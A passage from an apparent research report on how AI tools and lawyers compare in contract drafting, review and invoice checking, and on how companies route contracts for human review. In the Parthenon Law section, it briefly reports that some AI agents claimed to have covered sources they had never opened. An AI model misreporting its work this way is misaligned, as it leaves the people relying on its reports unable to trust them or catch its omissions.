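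The 47.5% is not a simple failure rate, because a competent lawyer might also leave out some of the consequences for start-ups that the commentary stresses, such as problems in a later sale of the company. Shin did not test any lawyers. Opus condensed the commentary into the answer key and graded the answers, including its own, so its scores may be too high. The drafting test used only six contracts.

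### Drafting contracts

The most detailed comparison of AI and lawyers on drafting is *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, which the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai published in September 2025. It tested 13 AI tools, seven of them built for legal work, against in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Practising lawyers contributed 30 drafting tasks, and the researchers graded 450 drafts, partly by automated scoring and partly by expert review. They counted a draft as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate.

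According to LawSites, a legal technology news site, the lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time and the AI tools 57% on average. The best lawyer scored 70%, while the AI tools ranged from 44% to 73.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Reliability therefore differed far more from one AI tool to another than between the lawyers' and AI tools' averages.

The best tool's lead over the best lawyer is also small. If each completed all 30 tasks, the tool produced 22 reliable drafts and the lawyer produced 21. With so few tasks, a tool that succeeds 22 times could have a true success rate from about 56% to 86%. Even the best participants got more than a quarter of first drafts wrong. This result is more useful for a company because it means someone has to check first drafts whether AI or a lawyer wrote them.

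The lawyers and the AI tools made different mistakes. In one task, the lawyer copied the other party's full details from a screenshot, while every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details. The lawyers were also better at understanding what the client wanted, combining several sources, and avoiding needless concessions to the other side. The tools were more consistent with routine details. When a task specified a 10% penalty, every tool wrote 10%, but one lawyer wrote 9%.

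A salesperson who knows the customer could probably correct a wrong company name, but a needless concession is harder to spot because the clause may be valid, clearly written and acceptable to the customer. The checker has to know what the company could have asked for to recognise it.

In tasks with high legal risk, the legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of drafts and the general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. One of these tasks called for a penalty clause that might be unenforceable under New York law. The result suggests that AI can alert a self-service user to a problem that a lawyer's draft would not mention. It is weaker evidence that the lawyers missed the risks, since a lawyer drafting a clause may not think to add a memo about it. A warning protects the company only if the reader stops and asks for help.

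LegalBenchmarks.ai also surveyed 72 lawyers who use AI for legal work. Only 6% required perfect accuracy before they would use a tool, and 55% were comfortable with accuracy below 90%. When asked what would most increase their use of AI, 35% chose easier verification, 23% better handling of context and 21% greater accuracy. These preferences make sense if the lawyers expect to check every draft anyway, because easier verification would then save them time on each one.

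The survey's sample leaves out lawyers who avoid AI, some of whom may do so because they want higher accuracy, so it is better evidence of what current users want than of what the profession thinks. National Law Review's *Behind the 97%* (2025) questioned the method behind the survey's most quoted figure, that 97% of lawyers use generative AI.

### Checking invoices and answering questions

AI's largest measured lead over people is in checking law firms' bills, a back-office job. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), Onit's second study, used 50 real and synthetic invoices with 492 line items. Participants applied written billing rules, such as limits on expenses and a ban on combining unrelated tasks in one entry. A panel of nine experienced reviewers wrote the answer key.

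The best models correctly decided whether to approve or dispute 92% of invoices, compared with 72% for experienced lawyers. When identifying individual charges that broke the rules, the best model had an F-score of 81%, compared with 43% for the experienced lawyers. The lawyers took over three minutes per invoice, while the fastest model took less than four seconds.

Onit sells software for legal spending, and parts of the set-up favoured the models. Its staff refined the models' instructions over several rounds, while the human reviewers had one pass and no information about the underlying legal work. But the 38-point gap is too large for these advantages alone to explain. People may also be bad at applying a long list of rules to hundreds of similar entries.

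The invoice study is also unusual in comparing lawyers with non-lawyers. Finance and legal operations staff with at least three years' experience of invoices had an F-score of 37% on individual charges, only slightly below the experienced lawyers. The researchers also asked reviewers whether they would dispute each invoice, given the business relationship and other practical concerns. The three non-lawyers matched the panel 82% of the time on average, while the four experienced lawyers matched it 71% of the time. The groups were too small to show that non-lawyers are better, but the results give no reason to reserve invoice review for lawyers.

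The nine panel members mostly agreed on which charges to dispute but often disagreed about why. Their agreement on reasons was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A tool can therefore correctly flag a charge but give a reason that the law firm will contest, so somebody has to be able to defend the dispute.

AI also did well in a test of short answers about contract law. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 US contract law professors to write 40 questions like those first-year students ask, and to answer some of them. Two AI systems answered the same questions. The professors then compared a colleague's answer with an AI answer 2,918 times, without knowing which was which, and each time chose the one they would rather give a student.

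They preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to 40%. Their preference for the AI answers was almost as strong for hypothetical cases, which require applying the law to facts, as for questions about what a case or statute says.

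Longer answers won more often, though length and style explained only part of the result. The professors judged systems from 2025. Salinas and colleagues used another AI model to rank newer systems, all of which beat the professors on average. Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

This is the closest published test to an employee asking a chatbot what an indemnity clause means, and it suggests that the explanation will usually be at least as good as an expert's. But a student's question includes all the facts needed to answer it. An employee often really wants to know whether the company should accept the clause from a particular customer, which depends on the playbook, the value of the deal and perhaps a schedule that the employee never uploaded. About one in 28 AI answers was still harmful, and an employee is less able than a professor to recognise which ones are.

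### Complete legal matters

The tests so far use short, separate tasks, but Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026, tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole piece of legal work from a folder of documents. It has 1,251 tasks in 24 practice areas, with a median of seven source documents and 57 grading criteria per task. In one task, the agent must report how a change of ownership would affect a company's contracts, and the documents contain nine planted legal issues.

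An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey says in its launch post, quoted in ClawdBytes (2026), that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a separate test of open-ended legal research, uses the same all-or-nothing standard.

Under this standard, an agent can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail most tasks. In a July 2026 test by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026), the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models passed no tasks.

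Most of this difference arises because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a task has 57 criteria and the agent has an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is 0.936^57, or about 2%. The actual pass rate is higher because failures cluster in the harder tasks. If failures were independent, an agent would have to meet 99.8% of the criteria to pass 90% of such tasks.

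Harvey's standard is right for a company with no reviewer, since a buyer can lose money through a single missed termination right, but it is too severe for a company whose lawyer will check the report. If an AI meets 93.6% of the criteria, it fails between three and four on average in a task with 57, and some of those failures may be minor. A report with four gaps can still save a lawyer a lot of work if the lawyer can find the gaps without redoing the whole task.

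Results from late 2026 suggest that invented statements are no longer the main problem. In a newer version of its test, Artificial Analysis fails any task that contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented statement that matters to the result. GPT-6.2 Astra produced about three of these per 100 tasks.

Completing the whole task remains difficult for some of the newest models. In a run by Vals AI (2026) dated November 19, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5% of tasks and ranked 37th, although an earlier version of the model had led the July table at Artificial Analysis. The two organisations use different versions of the benchmark, so the results don't show that the model got worse. But a tool's place in one ranking is a poor guide to its performance in another set-up, let alone on a company's own contracts.

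Most of the remaining failures are omissions or mistakes of detail. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran 12,510 attempts at Harvey's tasks and sorted the failed criteria by cause. Missing facts were the largest named cause, followed by wrong or missing numbers and dates. The agents opened many files but often left facts from them out of the final document. Some agents also claimed to have covered sources they had never opened. A lawyer who sees only the report can't detect this, but software can by comparing the report with a log of opened files.

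Parthenon is software that addresses these failures by giving an agent a written procedure for each type of task and making it check dates, amounts, citations and required sections before it finishes. With GPT-5.5, this raised the share of criteria met from 79.8% to 89.9% and the share of tasks passed from 3.8% to 11.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of criteria met rose from 82.8% to 90.2%, but the share of tasks passed rose only from 11.8% to 12.0%. The software thus left lawyers fewer errors to find per document, but with Sonnet it produced almost no additional documents that could be sent without a lawyer's review.

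The improvement may be smaller outside the benchmark. Parthenon has 1,251 written procedures, as many as the benchmark has tasks, although Geng and Liu removed task-specific facts and answers from the procedures.

Running Parthenon with Sonnet cost $0.81 per matter, and Geng and Liu describe their system as thousands of times cheaper than a lawyer. The $0.81 covers only the model's computing and leaves out review, which 88% of the results need because they fail at least one criterion. If a lawyer costs $3 a minute, as in the earlier example, one hour of checking adds $180. The saving therefore depends mostly on how long the lawyer needs to find and repair the gaps, which Geng and Liu did not measure.

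### Which errors are left for a reviewer

AI's ability to do contract work varies by task, and so does the need for a human check. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025) reports that when Vals AI (2025) compared legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks, AI did better on four.

In invoice checking, the evidence supports letting AI make the first decision and having a person handle disputes and audit a sample. A missed overcharge costs the company the amount of the overcharge, and the company can withdraw a mistaken objection. AI leaves more errors in clause extraction, but a person can find many of them with little effort by rereading the contracts where the tool found nothing.

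Someone needs to check the parties' names and the commercial terms in drafts made from a template, and the salesperson may know these better than a lawyer. Drafts that involve choosing wording also need someone who can recognise an unnecessary concession.

The case for a lawyer is strongest when the company reviews the other side's form or has AI complete a whole matter, because current tools still leave out important points in both situations.

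None of these scores measures how many errors a reviewer would catch. In the first Onit study, the later version of GPT-4 missed 9% of the problems and the junior lawyers missed 15.5%. If a junior lawyer read each contract afresh after the AI, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, both would miss only about 1.4% of the problems. The mistakes are probably related, though, since a subtle exception in a schedule is hard for both to notice. If the lawyer read only the clauses the AI had flagged, they would miss all 9%, along with any real problems they wrongly dismissed.

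Reviewers can therefore miss very different numbers of errors from AI systems with the same score. Testing the lawyers separately does not show how many they will miss either, because a person may read a contract less carefully after seeing a confidently worded summary of it. To measure this, researchers have to give people AI output that contains known errors and count how many they correct.

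## Experiments on people who use or check AI legal work

Most experiments with AI in legal work do not count corrections in this way. Researchers usually give law students an AI tool, ask for a finished document and grade it. A good grade could mean that the AI made few errors or that the student caught them. These trials still measure how good the combined work of a person and a tool is, and how long it takes. A trial on court files gives more direct evidence, because the researchers knew which of the AI's recommendations were wrong and could see how often people followed them.

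### Drafting a contract with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a large language model affects people's legal work. The researchers ran it in the summer of 2023 with University of Minnesota students. They initially enrolled 60, replaced 22 who dropped out, and finished with 59. Each student watched about two hours of training videos and then did four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. For the contract task, students received the agreed terms and wrote a plain-English agreement of up to two pages between a homeowner and a house painter. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

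| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32.1% |
| Court complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21.1% |
| Memo to a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 11.8% |

The contract improved most on both measures. Its grade rose by 0.24 on a 4.0 scale, about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+, and it was the only task with a statistically significant gain in quality.

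The students recorded their own times, which included any checking they did. Yuvaraj suspects that checking will often cancel the time AI saves, but it did not on this contract, at least. However, the researchers had told students to stop once they felt comfortable sending the work to a supervising attorney. Nobody timed the second review that a junior lawyer's draft would normally get from that attorney, so the 22 minutes saved do not account for it.

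GPT-4 also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students. A student who scored one grade point higher than a classmate on another task could expect to score 0.56 points higher on the contract without GPT-4, but only 0.19 points higher with it. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, an earlier experiment with law exams, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found that GPT-4's effect depended heavily on a student's starting skill.

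Everyone in the trial had studied law at a selective school and could judge what GPT-4 wrote. The trial therefore can't show that a salesperson, who starts with less legal skill than any of these students, would gain even more.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's ability. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with two newer tools, both from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, a product for lawyers, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The 127 students, from Minnesota and Michigan, each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI.

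The figures below come from the 2025 working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on four of six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Invented statements in all the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

Both tools helped most with persuasive letters and with analysing a complaint. Neither tool improved quality on the one contract task, drafting an NDA. In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. Time savings of at most 37% could not alone produce gains that large, so most of the benefit on some tasks must have come from better work.

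The two trials therefore offer only weak evidence that AI improves contracts. GPT-4 slightly improved a house painter's contract, while stronger tools did not improve the quality of an NDA. The NDA may be so standard that students can write a decent one without AI. That leaves speed as the main argument for automating routine NDAs.

The invented statements in the table are escaped errors, since the students could have removed them before handing in their work. The 127 students did two tasks with each tool, making about 254 assignments per tool, so at most 4% of those written with o1-preview contained an invention. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students who used Vincent AI produced about as many inventions as students who worked without AI. The effect on accuracy more broadly was mixed. The clearest gain came when students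 used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had in front of them. People reviewing a contract also usually work from a single document in front of them.

### When AI revises a careful draft

A third trial from Minnesota separates the early use of AI, to understand the material, from its late use, to polish the result. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues, including Schwarcz, published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law, restrictions that stay with goods when they change hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper and sells training to lawyers, sets out the four steps:

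1. Students had up to 75 minutes to work out the legal rule from five sources and summarise it. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without notes or AI.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's problem, with their own summary at hand but without AI.
4. They revised that memo in 20 minutes, and everyone used AI.

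The students in the AI group wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, finished sooner, and then did better on the client's problem when nobody had AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had expected early AI use to leave students with a weaker grasp of the law.

In an interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the AI group's lead to better understanding. The lead disappeared once the researchers took the quality of the first summary into account. But students could consult their summaries while they worked on the client's problem, so better notes would produce the same pattern without better understanding. The results on the closed-book questions show only that early AI use did no harm.

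The trial supports starting the review of a long customer contract with an AI overview, but not relying on that overview alone. Students had instructions to read the sources themselves, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions.

The last step went less well. Students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, but some with strong drafts made them worse. Schwarcz speculates that these students were tired after nearly three hours, had little time, and accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer or repetitive. They may also have overlooked ambiguity in their own text, as writers tend to, because they knew what they meant. Part of the pattern could also be regression to the mean, since some high scores are partly luck and would fall on a second grading anyway. The experiment had no group that revised without AI, which would have helped to settle this.

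Even so, a contract reviewer should take the risk seriously, because small changes in wording can cost a party a lot of money. Suppose a supplier's lawyer has accepted liability for "loss of data caused by the supplier's negligence", and an AI tool shortens this to "loss of data arising from the services". The new version reads well, but it makes the supplier liable even for losses its negligence did not cause.

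Lijo's cost model omits this problem because it assumes that a repaired draft is sound. A reviewer who lets AI rewrite a contract can add errors to one that had none. Asking the tool for a list of possible problems and making the changes by hand is safer, as is having it return a redline that shows every altered word. Bednar and colleagues also advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time, but legal teams may find that advice hard to follow at the end of a quarter.

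### How a court's own reviewers missed defects

The fullest evidence on checking comes from court files, not contracts. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule for the other side without a trial, which is called a default judgment. In California, before a company that buys unpaid debts can get one, court staff must confirm that its papers meet a list of requirements. The papers must show, for example, how much the person owed, when they last paid, and who has owned the debt since.

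This resembles back-office contract work, in which a person searches long documents for answers to a fixed list of questions. The files average about 55 pages, and many are scans.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, began with an audit of 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. Law students trained by a lawyer checked each file independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the researchers went with the majority of three. They found that:

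- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.
- 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected first.

In the audit's random sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had a major defect, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the researchers audited. The court's reviewers were attorneys who looked at every case and had the authority to object. The researchers estimated from caseloads and staff hours that the reviewers had about four minutes per case.

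The audit's results are somewhat uncertain because it covered only six cases, and the students' agreement on individual requirements, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 out of 1. Still, the results suggest that unaided human review is not necessarily a safe alternative to AI. A company whose lawyers spend only four minutes on each contract may be paying for review that catches very little.

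### Checking the same files with AI

The researchers then built an AI tool, the Default Assistant, to help with these checks. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) extracts quotations or tables from them. The software discards any extract that doesn't appear in the file. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the extracts.

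Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students to test it. The students received 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys. Those with the assistant then worked in separate rooms from those without it. Each student reviewed 12 files against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per file, and both groups used the same checklist. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

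On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points (6.0%) more accurate and took 25.9% less time. Students without AI were already right about 88% of the time, so the gain amounts to cutting the error rate by nearly half.

The table compares 204 file reviews with the assistant and 204 without, or 1,428 decisions in each group. The counts of missed defects and false alarms are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

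| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 94% |
| Missed defects, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| False alarms | 144 | 76 |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The assistant showed students evidence they had overlooked, such as a table confirming the amount owed, and they stopped objecting to files that were in order. This saves time and avoids arguments, but it's less valuable when missing a defect is the more serious mistake.

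Missed defects fell too, by about eight. About six of those eight involved one requirement, that the debt buyer must not ask for more in the final request than in its original complaint. Students without AI found 61% of those defects, and students with AI found 94%. Students with AI did slightly worse on whether the papers proved the debtor's address, at 63% compared with 68% for students without it. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to read much into such differences.

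The results also give a rough value for *k*, the average time needed to find an error in the cost model. Students without AI found about 75% of defects in 49 seconds per requirement, which implies a *k* of about 35 seconds. Students with AI found about 84% in 37 seconds, which implies a *k* of about 20 seconds. If a contract tool had the same effect, reviewers would miss fewer errors.

The assistant helped most when students had to find an answer in many pages of evidence. They made 62% fewer errors about the amount owed and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment, and took about a third less time on both. They were only 18% faster at tracing the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning, and that difference could be due to chance. In contract work, finding a renewal date looks more like finding the payment date, while working out which of several amendments now governs the renewal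 looks more like tracing the owners.

### How often people followed wrong advice

Over-reliance is hard to measure because a person who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. Worledge and colleagues therefore counted the cases in which a student with the assistant followed a wrong recommendation and a student without it answered correctly. They found a few such cases on most of the requirements. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, and it helped them avoid more errors than it caused. They reported slightly more confidence than students without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

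This result is more encouraging than Lijo's test, in which an AI reviewer stopped looking up figures when told that errors were rare. Links to quotations probably helped, since the students could check a recommendation without searching the whole file.

The assistant's recommendations were right about 93% of the time, so students who reviewed them were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assistant made roughly 100 errors in 1,428 recommendations. If students corrected more than half of those but still made about 90 errors in total, they must have overruled correct recommendations around 40 times, introducing almost as many errors as they removed.

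For a low-stakes job such as extracting renewal dates, it may not be worth spending 37 seconds checking each answer to get one more right in a hundred, and auditing a sample would be enough. For decisions with serious consequences, it may be worth asking reviewers to record the passage that justifies overruling the tool. This rule could also make them overrule the tool less often when it is wrong, the danger DLA Piper pointed out, so a company would have to test it.

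### Highlighting works better than a summary

How a tool presents its results also affects how fast people work. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 students from nine US law schools to read three court complaints, answer factual questions about them and judge the strength of each case. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, others saw the complaint with important words highlighted by AI, and the rest saw both or neither. The data come from 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

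Highlighting alone cut the average time by 29.7%, from just over 22 minutes to just under 16. The summary alone made no difference, and students who had both were slower than those who had only the highlighting. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. The researchers could not establish why highlighting helped. A one-sentence summary can hardly contain the answers to detailed questions, so students had to go to the document anyway, and highlighting may have helped them find their way around it.

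Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries before publication. The average check took 83 seconds when the software highlighted the words that had most influenced each summary, and 148 seconds when it didn't. This result is the closest of these to the job of reviewing AI output, but it is only suggestive because the test involved two people and gave no score for the quality of their checks.

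Neither experiment shows that highlighting is safe when it is wrong. For the main trial, the researchers chose only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 summaries met. In contract review, the worry is that the software will fail to highlight a sentence in a schedule that removes the liability cap. However, Nielsen and colleagues found in a parallel study that students divided their time among the parts of a document in the same way with or without highlighting. If contract reviewers do the same, they would at least still look at the schedule.

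### People without legal training

Evidence on self-service users is much weaker. Nielsen and colleagues first tried their reading task on online crowd workers. The workers got very few answers right, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and many hardly scrolled through the document. They seem to have made little effort, so the result is better evidence about paid online tasks than about a salesperson who knows the customer and wants the deal to work.

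*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) examines lay people's trust in answers to legal questions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and UK lawyers. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to act on each answer. Only some of them knew who had written the answers. Participants favoured the AI's advice, although they could tell the two kinds of answer apart.

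That preference is not necessarily a mistake. Salinas and colleagues found that contract law professors also preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers in three out of four comparisons. The danger for a company is that people who can recognise a chatbot's style may still miss a wrong answer. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to include bad advice and see whether people became less willing to act on it.

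John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested whether chatbots express less confidence when they are likely to be wrong. In early 2026, they gave three publicly available services 60 short cases on Indian contract law, asked for a definite verdict on each, and had each service rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

| Service | Wrong answers, out of 60 | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 |
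|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI, in WhatsApp | 19 | 19 |

Suppose a company reviews by exception, sending an answer to a lawyer only when the AI's stated confidence is below 9. On these numbers, the lawyer would see three of ChatGPT's seven wrong answers, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's. A company should not use an AI tool's stated confidence to decide which answers a lawyer reviews unless it has tested how well that confidence tracks the tool's errors.

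The services probably sounded surer than usual because they were instructed to answer as a senior judge, as John and colleagues acknowledge. But employees also ask chatbots for definite answers, and the errors could matter in practice. In one case, a seller broke the contract, and the buyer hired a replacement and wanted the seller to cover the cost. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity invented a seven-day period, and a procurement manager who relied on it could lose the right to recover the money.

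John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Nearly 79% had come across a court case invented by AI, and 81.6% knew that citing one in court could be punished as contempt. Yet 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI, and 52.6% checked its output only "sometimes".

Students who had come across invented cases several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that people start to check after a bad experience. It is just as plausible that students who check more find more invented cases, because a student who never checks a citation will rarely find out that it was invented. If so, some of the 21% who said they had never seen an invented case had probably seen one and believed it. The survey used a convenience sample and relied on students' own accounts, so it can't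 distinguish between these explanations.

None of these experiments gave lawyers and self-service users the same AI-drafted contract and counted the errors each group caught. Lawyers and finance staff did about equally well in Onit's study, but they were reviewing invoices without AI. Choosing between a lawyer and a salesperson as the checker therefore still depends on assumptions about what each can recognise.

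### Students, short tasks and few hidden omissions

Law students are convenient stand-ins for junior lawyers, but they don't represent either group a company has to choose between, because they know more law than salespeople and have less experience than in-house lawyers. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI than juniors, because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts. Testing this would require about 100 practising lawyers for three hours each, which Schwarcz says has been too expensive so far.

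The trials were also short. In the Default Assistant trial, a student who reviewed 12 files saw 84 recommendations, of which about six were wrong. Errors that frequent are enough to keep a person alert. A contract manager whose tool makes one serious error in 200 documents might go for weeks without seeing one. Choi and colleagues cite a field experiment with recruiters in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that people have less incentive to stay attentive as AI gets better. The tools in these trials are all older than the best ones now available, so the problem may be worse than the results suggest. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study inside the Los Angeles court, which would show whether attention fades.

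Participants usually had little at stake. Choi's and Nielsen's students received a flat payment, whatever the quality of their work. No participant would lose a commission by sending a contract back or have to explain a missed clause to a customer a year later. The first pressure would tend to discourage careful checking and the second to encourage it, so it is hard to say whether people check more or less carefully at work than they did in the trials.

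The largest gap in the evidence concerns omissions. The Default Assistant had to give an answer on each of seven requirements, and the researchers scored only those seven, so a problem outside that list could not count as missed. The drafting trials used marking schemes that could penalise a missing clause, but their published results are overall grades. None of the trials therefore shows how often a reviewer would notice an omission, such as an AI report on a customer's contract that leaves out the sentence lifting the liability cap.

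A company could test whether lawyers catch omissions more often than trained sales staff by planting omissions in AI reports on old contracts and assigning the reports at random to the two groups. If lawyers caught 80% and sales staff 60%, each group would need to review about 80 reports with a planted omission for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The company would need to spread these reports across many reviewers so that one careless person couldn't decide the result, and mix in enough sound reports that nobody expects an error in every one.

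## How organisations divide review, and what they report about its cost

Without such a test, a company has to set rules in advance for which contracts a lawyer will read, which a salesperson can send alone, and who handles the cases in between. Several organisations have published their rules or described them to journalists. They report a good deal about speed and savings but very little about the errors that get through.

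### A routing scheme, step by step

A company that reviews by exception needs a way to pick the exceptions. The scheme below combines steps from company policies and from interviews Thomas conducted for the International Bar Association (IBA). The scores and limits are illustrative.

1. The salesperson fills in a request form with the customer's name, the type and value of the agreement, the data the company will receive, and whether the draft is on the company's own form or the customer's.
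2. Software gives the agreement a risk score based on its value, liability cap, data and governing law (the state or country whose law applies).
3. AI compares each clause with the playbook and marks it green, yellow or red.
4. If the score is 0 or 1 and every clause is green, the software approves the agreement automatically. A score of 2 or 3, or a yellow clause, sends it to a contract manager. A score of 4 or more, or a red clause, sends it to a lawyer.
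5. For each escalated agreement, the software names one person who has authority to accept the risk.
6. A log keeps the AI's output, the final text, the decision, the reason for it and the name of whoever made it.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $250,000 | Over $250,000 |
| Liability cap | Up to one year's fees, or the template's own wording | Up to two years' fees | Higher, or no cap |
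| Data the company will hold | None about individuals | Business contact details | Other personal data |
| Governing law | Home state | Another state on an approved list | Anywhere else |

The salesperson's NDA scores 0 because it involves no payment, the prospect sends no personal data, and the template supplies the liability wording and the governing law. The AI finds no departure from the playbook, so the software approves the NDA. The salesperson still checks the names and dates before an authorised person signs. If the prospect asks for three years of confidentiality instead of two, the software still approves the NDA because the playbook allows three. A request for five years turns the clause yellow, and a contract manager decides.

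The customer's own form is harder. Suppose the order is worth $40,000, the company will hold business contact details, and home-state law applies. The form caps liability at one year's fees, but a sentence in a schedule removes the cap for loss of data. If the AI finds that sentence, the liability cap scores 3 points, the total is 4, and the contract goes to a lawyer. If the AI misses it, the total is 1 and the software approves the contract without a lawyer seeing it.

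A simpler rule avoids this by sending every contract on the other side's form to a lawyer, whatever its score. The salesperson knows whose form it is, and usually the contract's value, without reading it, but a person or a tool has to read the contract to find the liability cap. A company should therefore base its most important escalation rules on facts it has before the AI starts work.

Such rules can fail if people work around them. Janie Trice, head of legal at the recruitment firm WittKieffer, told Thomas that someone will always try to game the system. For example, a salesperson could split a $52,000 order in two to keep each part under $50,000, so the software should add up all of a customer's orders.

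The log matters because an approval without a reason is of little use two years later. Stacey Quaye of Tipalti uses the term "shadow rationale" for the problem of a system recording the approval but the reasons remaining in conversations that nobody filed. Quaye recommends recording the decision, the reason and the owner in one place.

Companies also use this information to adjust their thresholds. If contract managers have approved 200 yellow confidentiality clauses unchanged, the company can reasonably turn that rule green. But records of escalated cases can only show that a rule is too strict, so somebody has to read contracts that the software approved to find out whether a rule is too loose.

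### Self-advice and the cost of rescue

Under a "front door" policy, staff try self-service first instead of going straight to a lawyer, and exceptions go into a queue. Sally Wokes, a partner at the law firm Slaughter and May and an officer of an IBA committee, told Thomas that this requires regular updates to playbooks and templates, frequent training and spot checks. This work takes lawyers' time, which a company should subtract from the hours that self-service saves.

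*Contract AI Must Serve Business Users*, an interview summary from the private-company research firm Sacra, gives a less favourable account from a lawyer at a healthcare company. The lawyer said contract software helps the legal team only if non-legal staff can use it. In the lawyer's experience, such systems work while a request follows the expected path but stall when something unusual happens, and the legal team then has to move the request along by hand. The lawyer also described heavy set-up work and slow support with Luminance's software.

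This is one lawyer's experience, so it shows how self-service can fail but not how often. As a rough illustration, suppose a lawyer needs 5 minutes to check a routine NDA and 30 minutes to resolve one that gets stuck in self-service. Self-service then saves the lawyer time only if fewer than one request in six gets stuck. Checking 100 NDAs would take the lawyer 500 minutes, while self-service would take 300 minutes of the lawyer's time if one in ten got stuck and 750 if one in four did.

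Wokes and the healthcare lawyer broadly agree that business staff should submit requests, obtain approvals and answer basic questions, while lawyers keep the work that needs judgement. Differences in preparation may explain their different experiences. In a November 2025 survey of 51 US in-house legal professionals by the vendor Docusign, 61% named a lack of strong processes as a top challenge. Playbooks often exist only in spreadsheets or in senior lawyers' heads, according to Docusign's *Legal Contract AI*, so salespeople cannot use them to answer their own questions.

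### Companies that limit what customers can change

GitLab, which sells software for programmers, publishes its rules for sales staff. The rules don't mention AI, but they show how a company can use self-service to speed up contract preparation and still require legal approval. According to GitLab's *Sales Guide*, salespeople can start an NDA or a master agreement (general terms for a series of orders) through a self-service workflow. But nobody in sales may sign an agreement, and the legal team must approve every document before signature.

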